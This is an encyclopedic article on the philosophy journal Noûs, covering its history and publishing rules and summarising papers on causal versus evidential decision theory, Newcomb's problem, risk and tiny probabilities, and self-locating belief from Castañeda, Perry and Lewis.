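# Noûs, the philosophy journal, and its papers on decision theory, self-location, agency and machine minds

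## The journal and how its papers are chosen here

*Noûs* is a peer-reviewed quarterly philosophy journal published by Wiley. Its title is the Greek word for mind or intellect. Hector-Neri Castañeda founded it in 1967 at Wayne State University in Detroit. It has become one of the most cited general journals in analytic philosophy, the tradition that relies on explicit argument, careful definition and, often, formal logic. It covers many areas of philosophy, so a paper on the meaning of proper names can appear next to one on the fairness of lotteries. The news site Daily Nous and the AI company Nous Research are unrelated to the journal.

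### From Detroit to Wiley

Castañeda emigrated from Guatemala to the United States in 1948. He studied at the University of Minnesota under Wilfrid Sellars, a leading American philosopher of the period, and took his doctorate there in 1954 with a dissertation on the logic of moral reasoning. After a year at Oxford and a temporary post at Duke, he taught at Wayne State from 1957 to 1969, then moved to Indiana University. He died in Bloomington in 1991. He wrote on ethics, metaphysics and the logic of obligation. He also had a lasting interest in self-reference, including what a person does when she thinks of herself as "I" and how someone else can report that thought. A 1967 paper of his comes up below, in the discussion of beliefs about who and where one is.

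The journal moved with its founder, Castañeda, from Wayne State University to Indiana University. The catalogue record at the Center for Research Libraries (CRL) dates the first issue to March 1967 and shows a gradual handover. Wayne State's philosophy department was responsible for the first issues. Wayne State University Press published the journal from November 1969 with support from both universities, and Indiana took over in 1972. The German library catalogue AGGB-Katalog lists Indiana as the responsible body until 1991, the year Castañeda died. By 1997 the publisher was Blackwell, which later became part of Wiley.

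Castañeda once owned the journal himself, according to the epistemologist Ernest Sosa in Daily Nous' *Sosa Comments on Experiences with Wiley* (2023). Sosa, who signed as editor-in-chief of *Noûs*, was writing in May 2023, when philosophers were arguing about Wiley's treatment of another of its titles, *The Journal of Political Philosophy*. He said that Wiley had never pressed him to bend editorial policy to business aims. When a reader asked about ownership, he replied that the journal's move from Castañeda to Blackwell had "no effect whatever on the editorial side". Sosa has an interest in defending the journal, but he is also the person best placed to know. Other readers were less worried about Wiley than about Sosa's own position, since he was also editor-in-chief of *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. One thought it unhealthy for the discipline that a single person should head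 two such prestigious journals. An anonymous commenter replied that the two journals had twelve editors, all with equal authority. If so, the editor-in-chief has less power over any one submission than the title suggests, but an anonymous comment is weak evidence.

PJIP's *Philosophy Journal Directory* lists *Noûs* as triple-anonymous, meaning that authors and referees do not know each other's identities and the editor who decides does not know the author's name. The directory gives a limit of 15,000 words, compared with 8,000 at *Mind* and 4,000 at *Analysis*. The papers discussed below often need the extra room to state a puzzle, prove something about it and answer objections. The directory also lists a CiteScore, roughly the average number of citations per recent paper, of 5.5 for *Noûs*, compared with 6.3 for *The Philosophical Review* and 4.4 for *Mind*.

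*Noûs* has two annual supplements. *Philosophical Perspectives*, a supplement since 1996, publishes original essays, with each volume limited to one main area of philosophy. *Philosophical Issues* began as a separate publication, with its first nine volumes published by Ridgeview Publishing Company in the 1990s, and became a supplement to *Noûs* in 2000. It consists of invited papers on a particular area. These papers do not compete with open submissions, so publication in *Philosophical Issues* is not equivalent to publication in *Noûs*.

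### One year's papers

The directory describes the journal as covering all of philosophy and its history, with no required method. The 2024 volume gives a better idea of what the journal publishes in practice. PhilArchive, an open repository where philosophers deposit their work, has abstracts for many of that year's *Noûs* papers, but not all.

Some papers are about what there is. Nathaniel Baron-Schmitt argues that the most basic kind of causation is a thing making another thing do something. On the orthodox view, it is one event causing another. John Horden and Dan López de Sa argue that countries and cities are material objects, typically aggregates of land and infrastructure. Other papers start from a practice and ask what it involves. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Lea Morris argue that understanding a mathematical proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. Chad Lee-Stronach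 argues that legal standards of proof reduce to thresholds of probability, and tries to show that this does not justify finding people liable on statistics alone. Poppy Mankowitz uses linguistics to argue that "good" is ambiguous and that one of its meanings is moral. Michael Zhao defends honoring sunk costs, which economists usually treat as a mistake.

The volume also includes a paper on the ethics of machine learning, in which Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a prediction can itself be open to moral criticism, apart from the harm done by decisions based on it. Alexandria Boyle argues that when researchers ask whether an animal or other nonhuman has some human capacity, they can productively treat the question as whether the nonhuman's capacity and the human one belong to the same natural kind.

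The volume also has many papers on rational choice and rational belief. Melissa Fusco and J. Dmitri Gallow both write on causal decision theory, and David Builes writes on how to divide one's confidence among the people one might be. Papers like these assume a small technical vocabulary, most of which can be explained using a single bet as an example.

### Credence, possible worlds and expected utility

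Suppose Ana does not know whether it will rain tomorrow. A *possible world* is a way things might be, specified in every detail. It rains tomorrow in some of the worlds Ana cannot rule out and stays dry in the others. Her *credence* in rain is her degree of belief that it will rain, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. One can picture it as the share of her total confidence that falls on the rainy worlds. If it is 0.3, the remaining 0.7 falls on the dry ones.

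A friend now offers her a bet. It costs 4 euros and pays back 10 if it rains. If Ana takes it she ends up 6 euros ahead in the rainy worlds and 4 euros behind in the dry ones. Utility is a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing, and for stakes this small it does no harm to count each euro as one unit. The *expected utility* of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the bet that is

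0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−4) = 1.8 − 2.8 = −1.

Declining has an expected utility of 0, so Ana should decline. If her credence in rain had been 0.5, the expected utility of accepting would have been 3 − 2 = +1, and she should have accepted. The break-even point is a credence of 0.4.

The example is easy partly because Ana's choice has no bearing on the weather. When an act is evidence about an outcome it cannot influence, causal and evidential decision theory disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum. The example is also easy because the stakes are modest. Cases with very small chances and very large prizes are harder.

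A person with a guaranteed prize is offered a swap for a 99 percent chance of one twice as good. More swaps follow, each of which multiplies the chance of winning by 0.99 and doubles the value of the prize. Every swap therefore multiplies expected utility by 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, so a person who maximizes expected utility accepts them all. After a thousand swaps, the chance of winning anything is about 1 in 23,000. More swaps can make that chance as small as one likes, and the gamble will still have far higher expected utility than the guaranteed prize.

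Beckstead and Thomas (2024) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of enormous gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory allows A to beat B, and B to beat C, without A beating C. The chain of swaps, in which each step adds a little risk in exchange for a much larger prize, makes it fairly clear why there is no fourth option. Someone who dislikes the end of the chain can refuse one of the swaps, no matter how large the next prize, which is timid. Or she can agree that each step is an improvement but deny that the last is better than the first, which gives up transitivity. If she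 does neither, she has to prefer the long shot to the sure thing, which is reckless.

In everyday cases moderation looks easy. Francis, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, contrasts two people. One stays at home for fear of being hit by a car and runs out of toilet paper. The other borrows £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because they have a lottery ticket. Nobody wants to be like either of them. The theorem rules out a transitive theory that stays moderate however extreme the odds and prizes become.

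All those doublings assume that utility has no upper limit. If it has one, the prizes cannot go on doubling, and a person who maximizes expected utility will refuse at some point near the limit, which makes the theory timid. Without a limit, some gambles have no finite expected utility. For example, if a game pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each possible prize adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. In "Decision Theory Unbound", also in the 2024 volume, Zachary Goodsell accepts that unbounded utility in ethics creates deep puzzles of this sort, but aims to show that it is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

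Expected utility also makes no special allowance for caution. It weighs a loss only by its size times its probability. Andreas Mogensen's "Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future" considers the argument that choices made mainly on behalf of future people, whose attitudes to risk nobody can know, should by default give extra weight to bad outcomes. On this argument, preventing human extinction looks less desirable, because humanity's survival carries significant risks of its own.

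### Access, versions and the choice of cases

*Noûs* is a hybrid journal, as MPDL's *Noûs* entry records. Most articles sit behind a subscription, but an author, or more often the author's institution, can pay to make a single article free under a Creative Commons license. (MPDL is the Max Planck Digital Library, which arranges this for its own researchers.)

For everyone else, the relevant rules are those on self-archiving. Sherpa Romeo's *Noûs* record (2010), last modified in March 2023, lists separate rules for three versions of a paper. Authors may post the submitted version, the manuscript before refereeing, at any time. They may put the accepted version, which includes the changes made in review, in a repository only after 24 months. They may post the publisher's typeset version only if somebody has paid for open access. A reader without a university library can therefore either wait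 two years or read the submitted manuscript, which is a large part of why so many *Noûs* papers circulate as preprints on PhilArchive and similar sites.

The delay can be longer than that. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) released *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford in September 2020, and the journal printed it in June 2024, on pages 431 to 455 of volume 58. A PhilArchive entry dates it 2021, so the same paper appears under three different years.

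The wording of the abstract also changed. In the working paper, timid theories "recommend" passing up great gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, while in the published version they "permit" it. The change matters because a theory that allows a person to turn down the larger prize, without telling her to, fits only the second description. Anyone who argues with the preprint may be arguing with a claim that its authors have since revised.

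The following sections discuss individual papers on causal versus evidential decision theory, on beliefs about who and where one is, on what makes something an agent, and on what would count as a mind or as understanding in a machine. A paper counts as a *Noûs* paper only if a publication record confirms that the journal printed it, as the DOI and page numbers do for Beckstead and Thomas. Several of the best replies appeared in other journals and are credited to those journals. The papers were chosen for their arguments and for how closely they bear on one another, so they don't represent what *Noûs* mostly publishes, which in any given year includes a good deal about proofs, praise and the metaphysics of cities.

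## Causal and evidential decision theory

Some acts are signs that the world is already a certain way, without making it so. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, count it in an act's favor if the act is a sign of something good. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT), which Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and others developed from the late 1970s, count only what the act would bring about.

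### The two rules and Newcomb's problem

For an act A and a state of the world S, let v(A, S) be the utility of doing A when S holds. The rules are

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × v(A, S)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P_A(S) × v(A, S)

with each sum running over all the states. P(S | A) is the credence a person would have in S if she learned that she had done A. P_A(S) is her credence in S on the supposition that she brings A about. Philosophers spell out that supposition in different ways, but the usual causal view is that if S does not depend causally on A, then P_A(S) is simply P(S). Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates the difference with a watch. Learning that one owns a Rolex is evidence of being rich, since mostly rich people buy them, so P(rich | Rolex) is higher than P(rich). Buying a Rolex makes a person poorer, so P_Rolex(rich) is lower.

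In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, the two rules give opposite advice. Ana sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to leave the other one. Suppose he is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way people choose, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. Then

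V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

For CDT the predictor's reliability drops out. The million is in the box or it isn't, and nothing Ana does now can change that. If p is her credence that it is there, then

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(two boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Two boxes come out $1,000 ahead whatever p is.

### Cartwright on effective strategies

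An early argument for bringing causes into the theory of choice came from the philosophy of science, in Cartwright's *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (*Noûs*, 1979). Cartwright began with a letter from TIAA, which insures college teachers. TIAA conceded that buying its policy would not make her live longer, though its customers do live longer, on average, than those of ordinary insurers. Cartwright took it to be an objective fact that buying the policy is useless for prolonging one's life, despite the correlation. She compared this to the discovery by French canal builders that spraying oil on swamps checks malaria and burying contaminated blankets does not.

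Correlations can even point the wrong way. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease, exercise prevents it, and smokers happen to exercise a lot. Cartwright gives no figures, but these invented ones show the effect:

| Risk of heart disease | Exercisers | Non-exercisers |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 6% | 30% |
| Non-smokers | 3% | 20% |

Smoking raises the risk in both columns. But if 90 percent of smokers exercise and only 10 percent of non-smokers do, the overall risk is 8.4 percent for smokers and 18.3 percent for non-smokers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Cartwright's remedy is to say that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation that holds E's other causes fixed. Since the word "cause" appears on both sides, this doesn't reduce causes to correlations. She thought two worlds could match in every correlation and still differ in their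 causal laws.

An evidentialist can fairly reply to the TIAA letter that Ana presumably knows whether she exercises and how healthy she is. Once she takes that into account, buying the policy is no longer good news about her lifespan, so EDT gives her no reason to buy it. Newcomb's problem is harder because Ana knows nothing beforehand that would break the link between her choice and the forecast.

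Cartwright (2009) later criticized the paper's argument in *How To Do Things With Causes*: "The conclusion is correct. But my argument for it was no good." Her test holds the other causes fixed, which people who act on the world seldom manage to do. When California quickly cut class sizes across the state, it needed far more teachers and classrooms than it had. Poor teaching and poor facilities offset the benefit of smaller classes, and reading scores did not rise as hoped. A true causal law can therefore be a bad guide to what a policy will do. This means P_A(S) can be hard to estimate even for someone who knows the relevant laws, but it doesn't undermine CDT itself, because CDT evaluates an act by what it would bring about in the particular situation.

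### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take two usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis, a two-boxer, replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, a four-page paper that *Noûs* published in 1981. He argues that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was not there when they chose, and that they are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He calls this pre-rewarding, since the money comes before the choice and the choice does not cause it.

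Lewis then asks whether one-boxers have to accept this reply. It would help his side if everyone agreed that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality is. He concludes, with regret, that one-boxers can consistently deny this.

To show why, he imagines that the predictor instead leaves the million only for people expected to choose irrationally *by the standard of EDT*, and convinces everyone that the predictions will be right. Suppose taking one box is irrational by that standard. Then the million almost certainly goes with one-boxing, which makes one-boxing the better choice under EDT. If taking two boxes is irrational, the same reasoning makes two-boxing the better choice. If the two choices tie, neither is irrational and there is never a million, but then two boxes are worth $1,000 more, so the choices don't tie. Every case ends in contradiction, so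 no predictor could carry out this policy.

Someone suggested to Lewis that a follower of EDT might reason that she will surely choose rationally, that there is therefore no million, and that she should take both boxes. He replied that a person who is already sure what she will do is no longer deliberating. So a one-boxer can never expect, when she chooses, that the irrational option will bring riches, because she would count that expectation as a reason to take it. Lewis called the result "a standoff", since two-boxers can still think the winnings prove nothing while one-boxers think they prove a great deal.

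Arif Ahmed and Huw Price restated the case for one-boxing in *Erkenntnis* in 2012. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) sets out their argument. They argue that one-boxing foreseeably does better, because everybody can see that its average return is higher, and that CDT therefore commits people to the foreseeably worse option. They conclude that it is rational to take one box. A causal theorist can accept the averages and reject the conclusion, because the averages compare people who had different sums in front of them.

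Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (*Mind*, 2019) develops that reply with a variant in which the million goes to people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take two, one-boxers end up far richer on average. But nobody would infer that a green-eyed person should leave the $1,000 behind. Wells argues that average winnings measure good sense only when everyone has had the same opportunities.

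He then builds a case in which they have, and EDT does worse. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. Ana can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Before she chooses, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay for the box. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the check and he expects her to take it for free, and leaves the light off if the box holds the bill and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin to set the light. Ana can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

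Suppose for simplicity that the predictor never errs. If the light is on and Ana follows EDT, paying for the box is a sign that it holds the check, so paying is worth a certain $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one in three chance of the bill and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667, and taking the box for free is a sign of a certain $4,000 loss. She would therefore pay in either case and lose $2,000 on average. She can foresee this, so she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. A follower of CDT faces the same odds from the coin, but looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

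Ahmed replied in 2020 that the comparison is unfair, because at the first stage the two people have different evidence about what they will do at the second. Weatherson doubts that an evidentialist can rely on this objection, because it would also defeat the original taunt. One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about what is in front of them.

To avoid the dispute, Weatherson offers a game in which the players' beliefs do not differ at the point where their choices do. A chooser sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has already predicted the chooser's plan for heads and for tails, hears the announcement and guesses the coin. If the announcement surprises him or carries no information, he guesses at random. The chooser's payoffs are:

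| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces Up. After tails, a follower of EDT assumes that the demon has foreseen her plan. In that case, announcing Down tells the demon that the coin landed tails and earns her 44, while announcing Up leaves the demon to guess at random and earns her 34 on average. She therefore announces Down, and over many games she averages 42. Dmitri Gallow has defended a version of CDT that also gives weight to what each announcement would earn if the demon had predicted the other one, which is 40 for Up and 22 for Down. Adding these to the earlier figures gives 74 for Up and 66 for Down, so a follower of Gallow's theory always announces Up. The demon then always guesses at random, and she averages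 127.

Weatherson is criticizing the inference from average winnings to rationality, and does not offer this as a reason to reject EDT. If the prize of 400 were instead anything between 0 and 60, EDT would have the higher average winnings, although neither theory's advice would change. It would be odd if the right choice after tails depended on a prize that one can win only after heads. So Lewis's standoff remains, and evidentialists need a different kind of argument.

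### Elga's dilemma and Fusco's reply

Ahmed supplied one using deterministic laws, which, together with the complete state of the world at one time, fix its state at every other time. Elga (2021) turned Ahmed's cases into a short general proof in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, which appeared in *Analysis* in 2022. Let D be the proposition that a particular set of deterministic laws holds. Ana's evidence favors D, so her credence in it is above one half. She can raise her hand or keep it down. A later section discusses whether an act that the laws already settle can be free.

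In "Betting on the laws", raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. All she cares about is being right:

| | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | 1 | 0 |
| Keep it down | 0 | 1 |

In "Newcomb on the past", she cares about H, the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 was one from which, given D, it follows that she raises her hand now. The truth of H is worth a large amount M to her, and keeping her hand down is worth a small amount T:

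| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

Ana can't causally affect the laws or the year 1900. A causal theorist will therefore want her to raise her hand in the first problem, since D is probably true, and keep it down in the second, since that earns T either way. Elga proves that a theory can't recommend both if it values an act by its expected utility on the supposition that she performs it.

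The reasoning goes like this. If Ana raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. So on the supposition that she raises it, H is at least as probable as D. If she keeps her hand down and D is true, H must be false. So on that supposition, H is at most as probable as not-D. Raising her hand wins "Betting on the laws" only if P_raise(D) is greater than P_keep(not-D). Putting these together,

P_raise(H) ≥ P_raise(D) > P_keep(not-D) ≥ P_keep(H).

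H is therefore more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand, and if M is large enough compared with T, raising it is the better option in "Newcomb on the past" as well. The proof assumes almost nothing about how Ana makes suppositions, so it covers versions of CDT that nobody has yet devised. It also covers EDT, but evidentialists accept that she should raise her hand both times.

Fusco, whose paper *Noûs* printed in 2024, accepts the algebra. She rejects the assumption that Ana evaluates both problems with the same credences. Ana may begin with the same ones, but the prizes affect what she is inclined to do, and her inclinations are evidence about what the predictor, or the laws, had in store. As she leans towards an act, her credence in each state S moves to

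P_new(S) = Σ P_new(A) × P(S | A),

a rule known as Jeffrey conditionalization. Only her confidence in the acts changes directly, and the rest follows.

Fusco illustrates the idea with a bus ride in New Jersey. Ana lives in Hoboken and can stay there or ride to Secaucus for free. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected Ana to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected Ana to go. If q is Ana's credence that she will go, CDT values staying at 10(1 − q) dollars and going at 15q dollars. If q starts at 0.25, staying looks better, by $7.50 to $3.75, and the more she leans towards staying, the better it looks. In a second version, the predictor has put $20 in Ana's bank account if she expected Ana to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. This is a Newcomb problem, and going is worth $5 more at every value of q. Ana starts with the same credences in both problems,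 but she stays in the first and goes in the second, and her credences in the two problems differ by the time she acts.

The same thing can happen with the laws. Ana leans towards raising her hand in "Betting on the laws" and becomes more confident of H, whereas in "Newcomb on the past" she leans towards keeping it down and becomes less confident of H. Elga's proof shows that she can't reach both verdicts from the same final credences, but a causal theorist need not claim that she does.

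One drawback of the reply is that it makes Ana's beliefs depend partly on which prizes are on offer, which Fusco calls a modest exception to the view that beliefs and values are independent. Another is that it departs from Brian Skyrms's standard account of shifting credences, on which a person becomes more likely to choose any act that looks better than her current expected payoff. With q at 0.25, that account leads Ana to stay in Hoboken for $10. To reach the $15, she would first have to let her expected payoff fall from about $6.56 to $6. Fusco allows this, since her rule permits any act that looks at least as good as the alternatives once one is nearly certain to perform it. Ana may therefore go to Secaucus, but she may also stay for the smaller prize.

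If Ana faces both of Elga's problems at once, she has only one set of credences and the reply no longer applies. Fusco answers that combining the payoffs creates a new problem, in which keeping her hand down is no longer better in every state unless T exceeds the prize for betting correctly on D, so CDT's commitment to taking two boxes is not at stake.

Another result in Elga's paper raises a harder difficulty. For any single set of credences that puts D above one half, no way of supposing the two acts can leave the probabilities of both H and D unchanged. Letting credences shift between problems doesn't help. A causal theorist holds that Ana affects neither the past nor the laws, yet the probability of H or D has to change when she supposes that she acts otherwise. Fusco does not say which. She argues that in a closely related case the right choice does not depend on the answer. That may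 be so, but the formula for CDT contains P_A, which her defense does not fully specify.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment argues that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory (CDT) and Ahmed's cases support evidential decision theory (EDT), and proposes a new rule meant to get both right. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* defends Lewis's version of CDT by either adding impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals or changing how one describes the decision.

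### Gallow on foreknowledge

Lewis thought that cases involving an oracle who has seen the future were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", in which the predictor works from evidence about the past. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge*, from the same 2024 volume as Fusco's paper, that the oracle cases pose no new problem for CDT. He thinks some of the supposed problems are illusions about what one controls, and others are problems for the theory of P_A. Suppose an oracle tells Ana that a fair coin will land tails, and somebody then offers her a bet on heads at a good price. If P_A simply tracks the coin's 50 percent chance, CDT implies that she should take a bet she knows she will lose. Gallow avoids this by holding the result of the toss fixed, because her betting has no effect on it.

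The remaining cases are old problems in a new setting. In one, a pauper must go into battle tomorrow. His chance of surviving is 10 percent without armor and 90 percent with it, but armor would cost his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Gallow assigns a value of 11 to surviving with the savings, 10 to surviving without them, 1 to dying with them and 0 to dying without them. Armor can seem like a waste of money, and EDT implies that he shouldn't buy it, since he is certain to survive either way and 11 is greater than 10.

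Under CDT the answer depends on what the pauper expects to do. Let c be his credence that he will buy. If he does buy, the armor gets him 10. If he doesn't, then buying it would have exposed him to the usual 10 percent risk and been worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If he goes without, he gets 11. If he buys, then going without would have been worth only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. So

U(buy) = 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c

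U(go without) = 11(1 − c) + 2c = 11 − 9c.

Buying is better if c is above 0.2 and worse if it is below. He should perform whichever act he is confident he will perform.

That is uncomfortable, but only in the same way as the Hoboken case, which had no oracle. Gallow also thinks the advice gets something right. The pauper knows that he will survive, but not that he will survive *whatever he does*. If he buys the armor, it very probably saves his life, and if he goes without, he keeps his savings and lives anyway. In either case, a friend who knew which would happen would say he had chosen the better option. Gallow still thinks CDT is defective because its advice depends on one's predictions about oneself, which is why he has proposed the revised theory that does so well in Weatherson's game. He claims only that foreknowledge doesn't make the defect worse, and readers who find the pauper's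 armor plainly pointless will not be persuaded.

### A use in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, have taken up this debate. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein published "Cheating Death in Damascus" in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. They defend functional decision theory, on which an agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure gave a certain answer everywhere that someone runs or models it, including in a predictor's forecast. Its followers take one box. Weatherson exempts their approach from his attack on arguments from winnings, although he thinks it goes wrong when a usually reliable predictor has made a known mistake. Such cases are less fanciful for software, because programs can have exact copies. The main example in *Can you control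 the past?* is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs that receive the same inputs. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but they must choose alike, and both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. CDT favors defecting, since neither program's choice affects the other's, while EDT favors cooperating.

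## Beliefs about who and where one is

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. A program that knows it has an exact copy might know everything about the world and still not know which of the two it is. Similarly, a man with amnesia may know a great deal about someone called Smith without knowing that he himself is Smith.

### Castañeda's editor

Castañeda's "On the Logic of Self-Knowledge" is on pages 9 to 21 of the first issue of *Noûs*, according to the bibliography at Philosophie.ch. It is one of several papers on self-reference that he wrote in the late 1960s. Shigeta sets out his best-known example, which concerns the editor of a magazine called *Soul*. Compare two reports:

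(1) The editor of *Soul* believes that he himself is a millionaire.

(2) The editor of *Soul* believes that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire.

Suppose the owners have just made Smith the editor but haven't told him. Smith thinks he is poor, and he has read that the new editor is a millionaire. He then believes that the editor is a millionaire, but not that he himself is. If Smith has instead just inherited a fortune and thinks the new editor is a penniless journalist, he believes that he himself is a millionaire, but not that the editor is. Replacing "the editor" with "Smith" doesn't remove the difference between the two beliefs, since a man can forget his own name.

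The word "he" alone is ambiguous, because "the editor believes that he is a millionaire" might only mean that the editor believes this of a man who happens to be himself. Castañeda therefore wrote "he*" for the pronoun that always means "he himself". Kapitan's "I and you, he* and she*" explains that if Arthur says "I am wise", nobody else can report his thought by repeating "I", because "I" would then refer to the reporter. "Arthur thinks that he himself is wise" attributes to Arthur a thought that he would express with "I". Castañeda held that no name or description can replace this pronoun.

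A logic of knowledge has to allow for people who don't know who they are. Some systems include the rule that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. But an editor who knows that it is raining may not know that the editor knows this, because he may not know that he is the editor. The rule is plausible only if it says that he knows that he himself knows it.

### Perry's trail of sugar

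*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry 1979) turned from reports of belief to explanations of action. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with every lap, until he realized that he was that shopper, stopped, and straightened the sack in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but now he had a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess".

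Perry stopped following the trail of sugar around the supermarket when he realized that he was the shopper making the mess. No impersonal belief explains this by itself. The belief that John Perry was making a mess explains it only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had believed that he was Charles de Gaulle, the belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would have explained it equally well. Adding more impersonal detail doesn't help. In a story of Castañeda's that Perry retells in *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023), a soldier performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. He could read every book about the hero of that battle without suspecting that he was the hero. Beliefs about time work the same way. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon sits still at noon until he realizes that it starts *now*.

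Perry considers several ways to avoid the problem, including treating "I" as shorthand for a description that fits only the speaker. But if he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, he still has to believe that he is that philosopher. The description may also be wrong. If he has forgotten that he shaved and went to the A&P instead, his belief about the bearded philosopher is false even though he is making a mess.

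Another proposal appeals to *de re* belief, which is belief about a particular thing, however one thinks of it. If Patrick believes that the dean is wise, and the dean lives next door to Frank, then Patrick believes of Frank's neighbor that he is wise. Perry agrees that in the supermarket he came to believe, of John Perry, that he was making a mess. But he could have had that belief and kept walking. If a mirror at the end of the aisle had shown him a man with a leaking sack, he could have believed of that man that he was making a mess, without realizing that the man was himself.

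Treating "I am making a mess" as true for some people and false for others also fails to explain why John Perry stopped, since any shopper can believe that it is true for John Perry. The explanation has to add that he believed it was true for himself, which is the belief that needed explaining in the first place.

Perry's solution separates what a person believes from the mental state in which she believes it. When he realized that he was the shopper spilling sugar, he need not have believed anything new about John Perry, but he entered a new state. Every shopper in that state will check her own cart, although each believes something about a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes another of his cases, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both believe that the bear is attacking that hiker, but he curls up into a ball while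 his companion runs for help. On Perry's view, they believe the same thing but are in different mental states.

Lewis instead proposed a different kind of content for beliefs. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One throws manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, but neither knows which one he is. Lewis concluded that the content of a belief can be a set of *centers*, where a center is a person at a time within a possible world. If a belief is only about the world, its set contains all of a world's centers or none of them, whereas the set for a self-locating belief can contain some and leave out others.

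### Whether such beliefs are special

Ordinary names cause similar trouble. Lois Lane will panic if she hears that Clark Kent has fallen off a roof, but not if she hears that Superman has, although they are the same man. Philosophers call this Frege's puzzle, and few of them conclude that beliefs about Clark Kent are a special kind of belief. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in their 2013 book *The Inessential Indexical* that Perry's cases are further examples of Frege's puzzle. Ofra Magidor reaches a similar conclusion in "The Myth of the De Se" (*Philosophical Perspectives*, 2015), where she rejects the main arguments for treating first-person attitudes as exceptional. Boër and Lycan had already attacked Castañeda's claim that his pronoun is irreducible in *Who, Me?* (1980).

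Cappelen and Dever also explain action without the first person. On their account, a person's beliefs and desires identify things to be done without specifying who should do them, and she does the ones she can. The two hikers can therefore have all the same beliefs, and the man under the bear curls up because he is the one who can move that body.

Defenders reply that Lois's confusion ends once she learns that Clark Kent is Superman, whereas the hikers already know who everyone is and still act differently. Differences in ability may explain the hikers, but they explain the supermarket case less well. Perry wanted the mess to stop and could have straightened the torn sack at any time, but he didn't know it was in his own cart. The belief he lacked again looks like a first-person belief.

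Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), also a *Noûs* paper, makes a narrower objection. Millikan grants that an agent needs a special way of thinking about herself but denies that it has to be indexical. The reference of "I" changes with the speaker. An inner name tied to the agent's own movements would always refer to her and guide her actions just as well.

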